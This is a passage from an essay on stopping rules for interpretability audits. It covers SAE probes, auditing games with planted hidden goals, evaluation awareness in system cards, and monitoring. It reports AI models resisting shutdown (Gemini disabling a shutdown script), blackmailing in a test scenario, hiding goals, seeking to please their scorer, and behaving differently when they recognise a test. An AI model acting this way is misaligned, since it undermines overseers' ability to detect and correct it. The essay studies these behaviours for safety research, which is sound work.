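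Other work also casts doubt on reconstruction as a stopping criterion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE probes on a wider range of problems and found that adding them to standard methods didn't consistently improve on those methods alone. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

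Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, disagrees about what the Google DeepMind result shows. He argues that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts and left nothing out, a classifier using only a few of them might not generalise better than a linear probe. On this view, the experiment tests whether relying on a few concepts makes a classifier more robust, not whether the dictionary is complete. Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiment, replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but one this large suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

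Marks's objection is strongest against the comparison of classifiers. The losses in the table are harder to dismiss, because the probe in those tests could use the whole reconstruction and still did worse.

The comparison also understates the usefulness of SAEs, because even an incomplete dictionary was enough to reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. While inspecting the latents, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this clue before training the final classifiers. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

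### Audits with a known answer

An audit that finds nothing is more informative if we know how often it would have found a problem that was there. One way to learn this is to plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an auditing game run by Marks and others, in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Because the organisers knew the goal, they could tell when an audit had succeeded, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

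A model that passes an audit is less likely to have a hidden goal if the audit has a higher detection rate. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and a one-day audit catches half of them with no false alarms. A model that passes has a 5.3% chance of having a hidden goal. If a three-day audit catches 75% of them, this chance falls to 2.7%. Repeating an auditing game with different time limits would show how much the extra days reduce this risk.

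Planted goals may be easier or harder to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, so these rates would be only a rough guide. Google DeepMind warns that deliberately constructed models can have odd features that don't generalise.

The game also showed that an audit's result depends on the tools available. Marks says that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. When auditors have access to that data, their success is therefore weaker evidence that the SAE explained the model.

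In 2026, researchers repeated the task without the data, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA pairs a model that describes an activation in words with one that reconstructs the activation from the description. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, AI agents using NLAs identified the root cause of the model's behaviour, a tendency to please the system that scored it during training.

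An audit can also go wrong by treating a change in a model's behaviour as proof that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. In "unlearning", developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who stopped after the test questions would have reported that the knowledge was absent.

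### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now use interpretability in the system cards and risk reports they publish about new models. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because an unsafe model can look safe if it behaves well only during tests.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. Researchers then took a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about the mechanism behind it, but the experiment was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

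The result depended on how far the researchers searched. Google DeepMind reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it resort to blackmail in the test scenario. If the researchers had ended their search at the first direction that stopped those remarks, they might have concluded that evaluation awareness had no effect on blackmail.

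Searching for directions until a model misbehaves would also be a mistake, because an intervention could cause bad behaviour that the model would never show on its own. Google DeepMind therefore recommends choosing directions by how well they suppress evaluation awareness and treating the rate of misbehaviour as an independent result.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. The measured rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested, so auditors relying on its words alone would have flagged at most three.

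The 5% cut-off leaves little room for error, because the method also reported awareness about 4% of the time in conversations from ordinary use. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the measured rate changed as predicted when researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic.

The choice of cut-off matters in a different way for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An AI investigator examines each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6,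 which was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

A cut-off of 6 therefore excludes cases in which awareness is merely present. The 43% is an estimate of how often awareness influenced a choice, so the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test could be higher. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the wording makes this distinction hard to see, and that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 addressed that question directly.

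Developers sometimes need to claim that a problem is absent, too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the models were trained, and an assessment of the models themselves.

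Anthropic rates the conclusion from each of these four as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall claim requires them to be at least partly independent. If models often recognise tests without saying so, that could undermine both the assessment and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation, along with harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

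### Stopping when the task is solved

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with a task where success can be measured, trying the simplest methods first, and stopping when one works. For research that begins with curiosity, they suggest exploring for at most about two weeks, then looking for a task that would test the findings. They allow one extension, with its own time limit.

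For example, in one of their own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and was told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They write that they "then stopped because it worked."

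Stopping there was sensible if the question was why Gemini resisted shutdown in this setting, because changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show that Gemini would accept a shutdown in every setting, or that it has no other reason to resist one. Someone who needed those conclusions would have to investigate further.

Nanda and colleagues reached this position partly because of their work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, but couldn't say how low it needed to be or what a lower error would allow them to do. A task gives researchers a way to judge whether the error is low enough. They acknowledge that a task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector can perform well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions of lying, while missing real strategic deception.

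Marks similarly doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. He contrasts this view with "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on exhaustive explanations, and says that anyone who counted on SAEs for that plan has good reason to be disappointed.

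### Aiming for a complete explanation

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, argues for the more demanding goal of mechanistic explanation in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing in a personal capacity. Gao compares testing a model only from the outside to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time. A debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once, and Gao expects a mechanistic explanation to do the same when behaviour can't distinguish a scheming model from an honest one. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict when it will fail on future models.

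Gao thinks a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour under the strictest available tests. One such test, like the one Tigges and colleagues ran on single neurons, replaces activations with ones predicted from labels and checks that the model still performs as well. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now and raise the fidelity threshold as methods improve.

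Gao sees progress since Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had 26 attention heads of 64 channels each. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The newer circuits also pass a harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution instead of over similar prompts. But it isn't yet clear how far the methods will extend to the models that companies release.

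Cammarata is also optimistic because he thinks researchers can study most neurons directly, without a dictionary. Doing so would remove the reconstruction error and the need to choose a dictionary size, although an auditor would still have to decide how many neurons and connections to examine.

Nanda is more pessimistic, and said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. A commenter on Gao's post argues that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate the answer. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks backup and negative components make even those difficult in practice.

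This objection applies especially to claims that something is absent from a model. A necessary and sufficient circuit for the coding assistant's false reports would explain those reports completely but leave out the second mechanism, because that mechanism plays no part in them. Ruling out other kinds of deception would require either searching for each one separately or explaining the whole model.

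The pragmatic approach has its own weakness, since the simplest methods may stop working. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. The Gemini investigation ended quickly because the model's reasoning revealed the confusion. With a model that reasons silently, the same rule could lead researchers to stop at a plausible but wrong explanation.

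Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards a more pragmatic approach. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

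Investigating a known incident and monitoring for new problems call for different stopping rules. An investigation can reasonably end when changing the suspected cause reliably changes the behaviour. A monitor has to keep working on behaviour nobody has seen yet, and a lack of alerts is reassuring only if researchers have measured how often the monitor misses problems like the ones they fear.
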